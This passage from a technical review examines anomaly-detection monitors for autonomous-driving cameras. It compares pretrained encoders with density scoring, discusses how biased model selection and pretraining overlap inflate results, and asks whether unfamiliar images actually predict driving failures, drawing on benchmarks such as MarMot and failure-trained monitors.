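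Larger test sets do not solve the other problem, which is that choosing the monitor uses knowledge of the anomalies. A team that picks the best of 20 monitors on foggy images may measure that monitor's performance in fog accurately, but the monitor may still be poor at detecting fallen trees.

In their study of graph detectors, Lu and Yan used half of the labelled test graphs to choose a saved version of each model and the other half to measure its AUROC. This removed about half of the gain from choosing with test labels, so that half probably came from choosing and measuring on the same graphs. The two best detectors kept their lead under every selection rule, but the order of the others changed.

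*Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* measured the effect on four medical and two industrial image sets. The team chose when to stop training in several ways, with or without anomalous validation images. The test images were separate from the validation images but showed the same kinds of anomaly. Averaged over the six sets, the AUROC figures included:

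| Detector | Last saved version | Chosen with normal images | Chosen with normal and anomalous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 0.547 | 0.562 | 0.644 |
| SkipGANomaly | 0.648 | 0.669 | 0.875 |
| PANDA | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.944 |

SkipGANomaly is a version of GANomaly with skip connections. PANDA starts with an encoder already trained on ImageNet photographs and pulls the codes of normal images towards a centre, much like Deep SVDD. Access to anomalous validation images raised SkipGANomaly's AUROC by 0.206 but PANDA's by only 0.002. PANDA led SkipGANomaly by 0.273 without those images and by 0.069 with them.

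A developer who uses a pretrained encoder still has to choose how to model its features. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) includes DFM and DFKDE, which fit different distributions to pretrained features. Each method's AUPR was the same under all four rules for choosing the stopping point, but the better method depended on the dataset. On one set of tissue images, DFM scored 0.503 and DFKDE scored 0.900. On another, DFM scored 0.995 and DFKDE scored 0.852. A developer without anomalous images would not have known which to use.

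Normal data gives little help with such choices. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of sounds inside electric cars, explains that a low reconstruction error on normal validation data does not indicate how well a model detects anomalies. Synthetic anomalies can replace real ones, but they may mislead if the real ones differ. Lu and Yan also cite an evaluation in which selection criteria computed without labels did not significantly outperform random choice.

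A team can still make its results more trustworthy by fixing the selection rule in advance. Lu and Yan give the example of EfficientAD, a detector whose developers report the final model's score instead of the best score seen during training. The organisers of the MVTec AD 2 benchmark keep the test labels on their own server.

### Nine detectors, three weather effects and four attacks

In 2026, researchers compared nine widely used detectors on simulated and real driving images. The detectors came from four families, which score images by reconstruction error, by density, by distance from normal features or with a GAN. A program created the anomalous images using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks. The attacks often change an image so little that a person would hardly notice.

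The team measured AUROC, AUPR and running time, and calculated F1 at five thresholds. Testing several thresholds is useful because a detector can rank images well but still perform badly at the threshold its developer sets, as the LSTM did in the SelfOracle experiments.

Distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently across datasets and types of anomaly, with density-based detectors close behind. Detectors that used reconstruction error or a GAN varied more and were less reliable under attacks and complex changes. Kratz's smaller test also found that on real roads, GAN-based detectors did poorly but an ordinary autoencoder did well.

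The anomalies all changed the appearance of an image and none added unfamiliar objects, so the ranking is little evidence of how the detectors would compare on lost cargo. The ranking also doesn't show how much of the advantage came from measuring distance and how much from the features used to measure it. Separating the two requires testing several scoring methods on the same features.

### Learning features by telling images apart

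An earlier study had already combined learned features with a distance score. In 2020, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues, in *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, trained a network to recognise each training image as a class of its own. The network f turns an image x into 256 numbers, and the probability that x is training image i is

P(i | x) = exp(f(xᵢ) · f(x) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ) · f(x) / τ)

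The dot product f(xᵢ) · f(x) measures how similar the two sets of features are, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. Training maximises the probability of the correct image. Images that look alike are hard to tell apart, so their features tend to end up close together.

This training needs no labels, but, like some triplet losses, it can push apart the features of two nearly identical frames of an empty motorway. After training, the monitor fits one normal distribution to the features and scores each new image by its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution.

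On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as normal and the rest as anomalous, the AUROC was 0.790 for birds and 0.745 for cats. Deep SVDD reached only 0.51 on birds in tests by Ruff and colleagues. A rival method did better on cars, ships and lorries. Ranjbar and colleagues suggest that backgrounds helped the rival method, since the ship pictures it rated most normal all had blue sky or sea.

Their method made some use of anomalous images. They report that performance was best after 90 passes through the data, but do not describe a rule for finding this point from normal images. They also offer a version that combines features from several layers, with weights fitted by logistic regression on validation data that must include both normal and anomalous examples.

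For driving scenes, they used the KITTI and BDD100k datasets, training on subsets such as clear daytime images and testing on other weather and lighting. They found that their features distinguished these conditions better than an autoencoder did. This test also covered changes in appearance rather than unfamiliar objects.

### Pretrained features with a density model

For the feature network, Keser and colleagues used *vision foundation models*, large networks that other teams had trained on huge image collections. They left these networks unchanged, with no further training on driving images. One was CLIP, which learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Grounding DINO learned to find objects described in text.

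The monitor passes the normal images through one of these networks and models the resulting features. Keser and colleagues compared five ways of scoring a new image. Two measure how similar its features are to the normal ones, one uses a one-class SVM, and two estimate the density of the normal features.

A *Gaussian mixture model* describes the normal features as several bell-shaped clouds:

p(f) = Σₖ wₖ × N(f; μₖ, Sₖ)

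Here f is the image's features, and cloud k has weight wₖ, centre μₖ and covariance matrix Sₖ. Several clouds can represent distinct groups of normal images, such as narrow streets and wide avenues, which a single Mahalanobis distance would merge. The team chose the number of clouds by minimising

AIC = 2m − 2 log L

where m is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the normal data. This rule requires no anomalous images. With 768 features, each extra cloud adds about 296,000 parameters, so it has to improve the fit considerably to be worthwhile.

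A *normalizing flow* learns a reversible function g that turns the normal features into values with a standard normal distribution. The density of an image's features then follows from

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J|

The matrix J contains the derivatives of g, and the last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space. The flow builds g from simple steps, each of which splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂:

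y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Two small networks calculate s and t. Suppose the features are (1, 3) and the networks give exp(s) = 2 and t = −5. The step turns the features into (1, 1), because 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. Reversing the step recovers the original second feature, (1 + 5) / 2 = 3. If this were the only step, the log density would be −2.84 + 0.69 = −2.15.

An adversarial autoencoder is also trained to produce normally distributed codes, but it can give the same code to an empty road and a road with lost cargo. A flow gives different features different codes because every step is reversible, so it preserves any sign of the cargo in the pretrained features. However, it cannot recover a sign that the pretrained network left out.

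### Results on hazards, fog and rain

Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow gave the best overall results. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the real road hazards of Lost and Found, 0.99 on synthetic objects inserted into Cityscapes images and 1.00 in heavy synthetic fog. The table shows the share of anomalous images that three of the monitors missed when they flagged 5% of normal images. (This is the reversed version of FPR95.)

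| Anomalies | Grounding DINO, flow | Grounding DINO, mixture | CLIP, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road hazards | 16% | 32% | 23% |
| Synthetic objects | 2% | 58% | 53% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 79% | 76% |
| Heavy synthetic fog | 0% | 17% | 26% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 26% | 62% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Real fog | 8% | 16% | 6% |
| Real night | 2% | 10% | 13% |
| Real rain | 35% | 60% | 26% |
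| Real snow | 4% | 24% | 5% |

The synthetic rain images show drops on the camera lens, while many of the real ones show wet roads after the rain has stopped. Wet asphalt changes less of the picture, which may explain why the best monitor missed about a third of these images.

Keser and colleagues identified the best monitor from the test results of 95 combinations of 19 network versions and five scores. Its lead on several datasets is too large to be mainly luck, but a developer testing on different anomalies could have chosen another monitor. With Grounding DINO, for example, the flow and the mixture both missed nothing on synthetic rain, but the mixture missed 58% of synthetic objects. A smaller version of Grounding DINO with a flow had the highest AUROC on real hazards, 0.96, but it missed 20% of synthetic objects, ten times as many as the larger version.

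In the longer version of the paper, Keser and colleagues use a few anomalous samples to set an alarm threshold. The conference version leaves out this step and describes no other way to set the threshold. These samples do not affect the table, because its 5% limit uses only normal images. The normal test set is the 500 Cityscapes validation images, so 25 images determine that limit. The set is far too small to test the much lower false-alarm rates that a car would need.

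The images of real hazards also came from different recordings than the normal images, although both show German cities in similar conditions, so a monitor could be responding partly to differences between the recordings. Testing it on hazard-free images from the Lost and Found recordings would show how much of the result depends on the hazards.

Such differences can be easy to detect. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) fitted a flow to measures of image quality in American road images from BDD100k, without using scene content. Simulated images from CARLA clearly stood out. Many real images from Europe were similar to the American ones, but some differed considerably.

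The best monitor is also slower than a small autoencoder. On an NVIDIA A40 graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed about 16 full-size images a second, compared with 64 for the fastest version of CLIP. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or using smaller images to save time.

### Features can matter more than the scoring method

The same benchmark helps explain why distance-based detectors do better. Keser and colleagues trained autoencoders on Cityscapes, with codes of 128 to 1,024 numbers, and applied all five scores to them. On real hazards, AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.77, compared with 0.88 to 0.94 when the same scores used features from the largest convolutional version of CLIP.

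The autoencoder codes also did poorly on synthetic rain, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.63, while the CLIP features reached at least 0.99. According to the appendix, autoencoder monitors missed more than 65% of anomalous images in every setting, but one result in its table is 56%. That table also appears to swap the one-class SVM and mixture columns, since its figures match the main paper's only if the two are exchanged.

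Keser and colleagues tested the autoencoder's codes but not its reconstruction error. In some of Mosin's experiments, reconstruction error detected vehicles much better than the code did.

A distance score does not compensate for poor features. One rival method measures an image's distance to the nearest normal images, using features from a road-scene segmentation network, which assigns a category to each pixel. Its AUROC was 0.68 on real hazards and only 0.42 on synthetic rain. The distance-based detectors in the 2026 comparison may therefore owe their success as much to their features as to the distance calculation.

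The source of the pretraining mattered too. The next table gives AUROC for networks with the same basic design but different training:

| Network, training and score | Real hazards | Synthetic objects | Heavy synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP, mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
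| Swin-B, Grounding DINO, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With ResNet-50, CLIP's broader training made the monitor better at detecting objects but worse at detecting fog and rain. With Swin-B, Grounding DINO's training helped in all four tests. More varied training data therefore does not guarantee a better monitor for every kind of anomaly.

### Do pretrained features replace triplet and adversarial training?

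Nobody has compared the three approaches on the same driving anomalies, but the evidence so far favors pretrained features as a starting point. They detected real hazards without road-layout labels, triplets or a discriminator. They also avoid one weakness of training only on normal road images, which does not push an encoder to represent objects absent from those images.

Additional training on normal data can make detection worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) outperformed earlier methods using DINOv2 features without further training. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet, which served as the normal data, lowered performance on three of four anomaly sets. This training may have discarded features not needed for the normal classes.

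CLIP itself learned through a similarity loss, bringing matching images and captions together and pushing others apart, so pretraining does not make these losses obsolete. CLIP's training data is far more varied than a road dataset. A triplet loss could still help when a developer has labels for a particular difference, such as the layouts that Wurst and colleagues wanted to distinguish.

Choosing a pretrained network remains difficult. DINOv2 was clearly the best network in the 2025 study, but in the driving benchmark one large version missed 84% of images in heavy synthetic fog with a mixture model and 70% with a flow model. One possible reason is that DINOv2 was trained to give similar features to altered copies of an image. Ignoring changes in contrast helps a network recognise objects but makes fog harder to detect.

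Features that describe more aspects of an image can also hide an anomaly among ordinary variations. Suppose a monitor adds up the squares of d independent values, each with a standard normal distribution on images without anomalies. On those images, the score has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). An anomaly that shifts one value by 4 raises the expected score by 16, which is four standard deviations when d is 8 but only 0.4 when d is 800.

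*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes the same relation in a simplified case, where the difference between TPR and FPR falls in proportion to 1/√d. *No Free Lunch* (2023) concludes that no detector can catch every type of anomaly without some assumption about what to look for. For a driving monitor, one such assumption is that objects on the road matter more than the colour of nearby buildings.

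### What the pretrained network has already seen

The "unseen" anomalies used to test a pretrained monitor may have appeared in its pretraining data. Keser and colleagues checked whether the pretraining data included their test datasets. DINOv2's data contained Cityscapes and ACDC, the source of the real weather images. But their best results came from CLIP and Grounding DINO, and Grounding DINO's training data did not include the test datasets. They conclude that the presence of test images in pretraining data does not explain the results.

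That check does not cover similar images from other sources. Grounding DINO learned from large collections of labelled everyday objects, so its training data probably included traffic cones and boxes, which also appear in Lost and Found. Its performance on these hazards does not show how it would respond to an object missing from that data.

Counting duplicates can miss this kind of exposure. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) checked CLIP's training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. It found none for nine datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs, leaving out drawings and other artistic versions of objects. This model did much worse on such pictures, which suggests that the original CLIP's success on them depended on having seen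 that style, even if it had not seen the exact test images.

Anomalies that resemble a network's pretraining data are not always easier for it to detect. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) tested such anomalies and found CLIP's features much less reliable on them than the features of networks pretrained with labels. The paper's explanation is that these anomalies can scatter through CLIP's feature space and land among the normal classes.

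A monitor in a car can sensibly use what its encoder learned from previous exposure to an object. A sofa on the road is anomalous because the driving system has not learned to deal with it, even if the monitor's encoder has seen thousands of sofas. Previous exposure is a problem only when a test on familiar objects is used as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on more specialised images, such as tissue samples and satellite pictures, to reduce overlap with the pretraining data. These images would be a poor test for a road monitor. A more relevant test would use road hazards that the developers searched for in the pretraining data and did not find.

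### Camera faults and unfamiliar cities

A monitor also has to keep detecting anomalies, such as a pedestrian lying on the road, as its camera ages. In 2024, researchers tested detectors on driving images with sensor damage, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every method. Even changing single pixels, as can happen when a sensor deteriorates, sometimes altered performance noticeably. Tests on images from a new camera may therefore overestimate how well a monitor works later.

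Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, examined a change of location instead. They applied three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes to images from Germany, the United States and Israel. The image sets ranged in size from 362 (Israel) to 49,004 (Karlsruhe). They also differed in cameras and labelling rules, so the study does not isolate the effect of location.

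For each pixel, the detector computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output and the typical output for the predicted category. It rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. Stricter thresholds greatly reduced errors in the remaining pixels, even on datasets the networks had not trained on, but left more of the image without a prediction.

The team treated a dataset as familiar enough if some threshold kept the error measure at or below 15% while retaining at least half of the pixels. Finding that threshold requires correct labels for the new images, which a car arriving in a new city does not have. A stricter test would choose the threshold on Cityscapes and apply it unchanged to the other datasets.

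## Whether an unusual image predicts a driving failure

Even a monitor that detects every anomalous image can raise useless alarms and miss failures, because driving networks cope with some unfamiliar scenes and fail on some familiar ones. Combining the two kinds of image with the two outcomes gives four cases:

| | The network drives safely | The network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual image | A strange billboard beside the road | Heavy rain at night |
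| Ordinary-looking image | A straight road in sunshine | A familiar bend that the network handles badly |

A one-class image monitor can get the rainy night and the straight road right. Making it better at recognising unusual images does not fix its errors on the billboard and the bend, because even a monitor that measured unfamiliarity perfectly would flag the billboard and fail to flag the bend.

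Hodge and colleagues describe a similar problem with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating conditions of a car developed for Europe. A rare European sign lies within them, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is in the training data because of how the developers configured the training. An image monitor might flag the Chinese sign or the rare one, but is unlikely to flag the third because it resembles the training images.

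*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore defines the ideal monitor by the network's errors. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the network's *scope* is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor raises an alarm exactly when x lies outside this scope. (For steering angles, a developer would have to allow a small difference between f(x) and Ω(x).) Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, for example if only one of them handles the bend. A monitor that looks only at images gives the bend the same score for both networks, so it must be wrong for one of them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even the training data often contains images outside the scope, since classifiers are rarely perfect.

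### From unfamiliar to unreliable

An alarm from an image monitor predicts a failure only if three premises hold:

1. A high anomaly score means that the image differs from the training images.
2. The driving network makes larger errors on images that differ from its training images.
3. These errors are large enough to cause a failure, such as a collision or leaving the road.

Concluding that the network will drive safely when the detector raises no alarm requires a fourth premise. The network must rarely make serious errors on images that resemble its training data, and the bend is a counterexample.

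Whether the first premise holds depends on the detector. Bouman and Heskes found that an autoencoder reconstructed some images almost perfectly even though they were far from the training data, so an unusual image can get a low score. A high score can also come from harmless detail that is hard to reconstruct.

The second premise tends to hold. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) found that corrupted driving images were easier to detect when the corruption degraded a network's output more. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error, because networks can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The premise also weakens as driving networks improve. If developers train a network to handle fog, a monitor fitted to older data may still flag foggy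 images as unusual, even though they no longer predict errors.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the rest of the car and on the situation. Mislabeling a distant building may not affect the driving at all, and a small steering error may disappear in the next image. The misleading painted lines in CARLA were equally unusual in every run, but the car crashed in only some runs. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that little research seems to exist on how detecting unknown objects affects later steps such as planning.

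### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the first premise. A detector should determine whether an image comes from a different distribution from the training images, but many detectors instead use a classifier trained on normal classes and measure either how far the image's features lie from the training features or how uncertain the classifier is about the label.

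These measures can miss unusual images and flag normal ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance of its features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A normal image that contains several objects can also make a classifier uncertain, because more than one label is correct.

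To measure how much information the features contain, the team also trained a linear classifier on labelled features of normal and anomalous images, which a real developer would not have. In a difficult test with ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest version of DINOv2. A nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better, so the paper goes too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one set of anomalies made it worse at detecting others.

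Li and colleagues argue that the usual remedies do not solve the problem. They examine larger networks, ensembles, combinations of feature distance and uncertainty, and training with substitute anomalies. They also consider adding an "anything else" class, which works only if its training examples resemble the anomalies that appear later. They cite autonomous driving as a field where the anomalies differ each time.

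Autoencoders and Deep SVDD do not learn from class labels, so the cats and dogs example does not apply to them directly. But the paper also criticises models that estimate the density of normal data, because this density alone does not determine the likelihood ratio.

The paper illustrates this with single numbers instead of images. Normal values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives high anomaly scores to values far from 0 in either direction and achieves an AUROC of about 0.86. Treating larger values as more anomalous gives 0.92, because the anomalies lie mostly above 0. The perfect model is therefore not the best detector here, but finding the better one requires knowing where the anomalies are.

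Experiments with images gave similar results. Using photographs of celebrities as the normal data, Li and colleagues trained the same type of normalizing flow that Keser and colleagues used. Flows that fitted these photographs better were not consistently better at detecting other images. The reasoning extends to reconstruction error and one-class boundaries, which also rely on normal images alone.

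Nobody appears to have published a direct reply. A defender could answer that a detector can be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity, and Keser and colleagues' flow detected most real road hazards. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining generally improves detection, but they object to treating such results as a solution because success on one set of anomalies does not guarantee success on another.

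Even a detector that answered their question perfectly would flag the billboard. For mild changes in appearance, they suggest that developers may often prefer a network that copes with the change to a monitor that reports it. Training a network to detect anomalies can also make it cope less well with such changes. In their test, training a classifier to be uncertain about substitute anomalies lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects.

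### Filtering Indian road images

Keser and colleagues tested the second premise by running three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on images of Indian roads. They ranked the Indian images by similarity to the Cityscapes training images, using Grounding DINO features and a flow, and measured the networks' performance on the most similar ones.

They measured quality by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each category, this metric divides the number of pixels that the network labeled correctly by the number that the network, the human annotator or both assigned to that category. If the network and the annotator each mark 100 pixels as road and agree on 80, the result is 80 / 120, or 67%. The mIoU is the average over all categories.

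| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most similar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most similar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most similar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

All three networks did better on the more familiar images, although the monitor had no access to the networks or their errors. This is good evidence that unfamiliar images are riskier on average. The reason is less clear, because the Indian images most similar to Cityscapes may also show simpler scenes, which are easier for any network to label. A second measure, the average share of each category's pixels that the network labels correctly, improved by only 1.3 to 2.4 points. For two of the networks, it was slightly lower at 25% than at 50%.

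Rejecting a quarter of the images raised the ResNet-50 network's mIoU by only 1.2 points. The gain of 5.8 points required rejecting three-quarters of them, which is more than a car could ignore while driving. In the detection benchmark, the same monitor flagged practically every Indian image at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. The experiment therefore ranked images that would nearly all have triggered the alarm.

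A network can perform better on average on the images a monitor keeps, even if the monitor is poor at predicting which single images will cause failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network fails badly on 200 of 1,000 images. The monitor keeps the 250 most familiar images, which include 35 failures, and rejects the other 750, which include 165. The failure rate is 14% among the kept images and 22% among the rejected ones, so filtering helps on average. But 585 of the 750 alarms are false, and the monitor misses 35 failures. Measuring the error on each image would show how closely the real monitor resembles this example.

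### Checking the driving network's answers

A monitor can also test the driving network itself by slightly altering the camera image and checking whether the network's output changes as it should. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) compared this method, called MarMot, with SelfOracle's reconstruction error.

MarMot has five versions. Four of them respectively darken the image, change its colour contrast, add noise and blur it slightly, and the steering angle should stay almost the same. The fifth mirrors the image, so a network that steers 0.20 to the right on the original should steer 0.20 to the left on the mirrored one. If it steers only 0.05 to the left, the score is the difference, 0.15. MarMot combines the scores of the last ten images, giving more weight to recent ones.

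For both methods, the team set the threshold at 1.1 times the highest score from seven normal laps. This rule needs no anomalous images, but it is not designed to meet a chosen false-alarm rate. A single odd image can determine the threshold, and recording more laps can only raise it.

The main tests used a small robot that followed coloured tape on two indoor tracks. The external anomalies were filters applied to the camera image, such as fog or blur, and physical changes, such as covered lines or an obstacle. The team created the internal faults by deliberately training the driving network badly, for example with wrong steering labels. Every recording in these tests ended with the robot leaving the track. The team also used recordings of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, with 65 failures in bad weather or changing light and 180 caused by faulty networks.

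The table shows the share of normal laps with a false alarm and the share of failures preceded by an alarm. For the robot, the two figures refer to the two tracks.

| Test | MarMot, mirrored image | SelfOracle, VAE | SelfOracle, convolutional autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, normal laps | 0% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Robot, image filters | 35% / 65% | 9% / 10% | 17% / 27% |
| Robot, physical changes | 44% / 56% | 10% / 10% | 18% / 11% |
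| Robot, faulty network | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 12% / 9% |
| Simulator, normal laps | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Simulator, weather and light | 54% | 100% | 18% |
| Simulator, faulty network | 43% | 79% | 48% |

The faulty networks on the robot show the same problem as the bend. The tracks looked normal but the networks handled them badly, and the VAE caught none of these failures. MarMot caught all of them because it tests the networks' outputs.

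In the simulator, the VAE detected every failure in bad weather or changing light and 79% of those caused by faulty networks. It could detect a network fault only indirectly, probably when the car drifted and the camera showed the road from an unusual position. Such warnings tend to come late. On the robot, requiring alarms four seconds before a failure hardly affected MarMot's detection of faulty networks, but most other methods got steadily worse as the required warning time grew.

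The best version of MarMot also depended on the vehicle. In the simulator, altering the contrast caught 88% of the failures from faulty networks, about twice as many as mirroring did, but only 17% of those in bad weather or changing light. A developer would need examples of failures to choose between the versions. False alarms would probably be more common on a new road than in the simulator, because the simulator's normal laps came from the networks' training data.

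Ayerdi and colleagues also tested the billboard case, using milder anomalies that did not make the robot leave the track. On the two tracks, the mirrored-image check raised alarms in 50% and 8% of laps with filters, and in 22% and 44% of laps with physical changes. The VAE raised none, but it had also missed about 90% of the harmful anomalies.

The AUROC for telling harmful physical changes from harmless ones was 0.42 and 0.41 with the VAE, 0.39 and 0.35 with the convolutional autoencoder, and 0.54 and 0.55 with the mirrored image. These figures are imprecise because each track had only nine harmful and nine harmless recordings, but they provide no evidence that a higher reconstruction error means greater danger.

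### Monitors scored by the failures they predict

Newer studies use failures instead of unusual images as the positive class. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors on two networks. LaneSegNet maps the lanes around the car, and it counted as failing when the lanes it found were off by more than 0.5 metres on average. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds, and it counted as failing when its path was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or led to a collision that the human's path avoided.

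The novelty monitors measured how unusual the networks' internal features were, using a Gaussian mixture model. The other monitors learned from labelled failures. The AUROC figures for predicting failures were:

| Monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of camera features | 0.636 to 0.679 | 0.500 |
| Novelty of bird's-eye-view features | 0.729 | 0.526 |
| Trained on failures, internal features | 0.780 | 0.844 |
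| Trained on failures, network's output | 0.825 | 0.900 |
| Trained on failures, both | 0.811 | 0.890 |

For VAD, the output monitor also received the car's motion and the driving command. Novelty somewhat predicted bad lane maps but barely predicted bad plans. The best monitors used neither the image nor the network's internal features.

Two features of the test explain part of this result. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they probably contained few real anomalies, and most failures occurred on ordinary-looking images. VAD also never controlled a car in this test, and a plan can differ from the human's by 2 metres simply because it is slower, without being dangerous. When the team counted plans that passed within 1 metre of another road user, the monitors trained on failures reached only about 0.70.

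Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, let three driving networks control a simulated car in CARLA. They trained a monitor on recorded failures to predict collisions, traffic violations and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. Its inputs are the network's internal descriptions of other road users, the car's own plan and the road. The monitor's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe frames, it gave advance warning of 50% to 73% of failures, depending on the driving network.

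The team chose that threshold on the test routes. With a threshold chosen on separate routes, the monitor caught 44% of one network's failures, while a simpler check for sudden changes in the planned path and controls caught 60%. Liang and colleagues did not compare their monitor with an image-novelty detector, but their results show that predicting failures remains difficult even for a monitor trained on recorded failures.

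Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used SelfOracle's crash recordings to test a method that adds snow to each camera image with an image generator and checks whether DAVE-2 still steers the same way. The method caught 72% of 196 crashes with an FPR of 15%, while SelfOracle's VAE caught 55% with an FPR of 5.8%. The paper reports a precision of 66% for the new method and 37% for the VAE, but it tested the new method on only 480 safe periods and the VAE on 3,142. With 3,142 safe periods, the new method's precision would be about 23%. The image generator is also too slow for use in a moving car.

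### Keeping an image monitor beside other checks

A monitor trained on failures learns only from failures that somebody has recorded, which is the weakness one-class learning is meant to avoid. Its predictions may become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. An image monitor needs no recorded failures and can warn that the car has left the conditions in which its developers tested the other checks.

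A warning that driving conditions fall outside the safety case can be correct even if no failure follows. In fog thicker than the safety case allows for, the evidence of safety no longer applies, however well the network drives. But an alarm about a billboard is still a false alarm if the safety case covers the road.

Consistency checks can also miss failures that an image monitor may catch. Suppose a network does not recognise lost cargo and steers straight towards it. It will probably also steer straight in the mirrored image, so the two outputs agree and MarMot raises no alarm. An image monitor with suitable features might detect the cargo. The consistency check may still reveal the problem at the familiar bend, where the image monitor raises no alarm.

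A car that checks for both unusual images and inconsistent steering raises more false alarms than one that checks for either alone, but it could limit the disruption by responding differently to each. It might slow down and save the recording if only the image is unusual, and request a takeover if the steering is inconsistent.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor by the hazard that remains when it is used and by the performance the system loses through unnecessary interventions. A developer could compare both figures with and without the image monitor to judge whether it is worth its false alarms. Advani and colleagues made a similar comparison when they added internal features to the output monitor, and they found no clear improvement. Repeating the comparison with an image-novelty score, on drives that include fog, darkness and unfamiliar objects,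 would test the image monitor in the conditions it is meant for.
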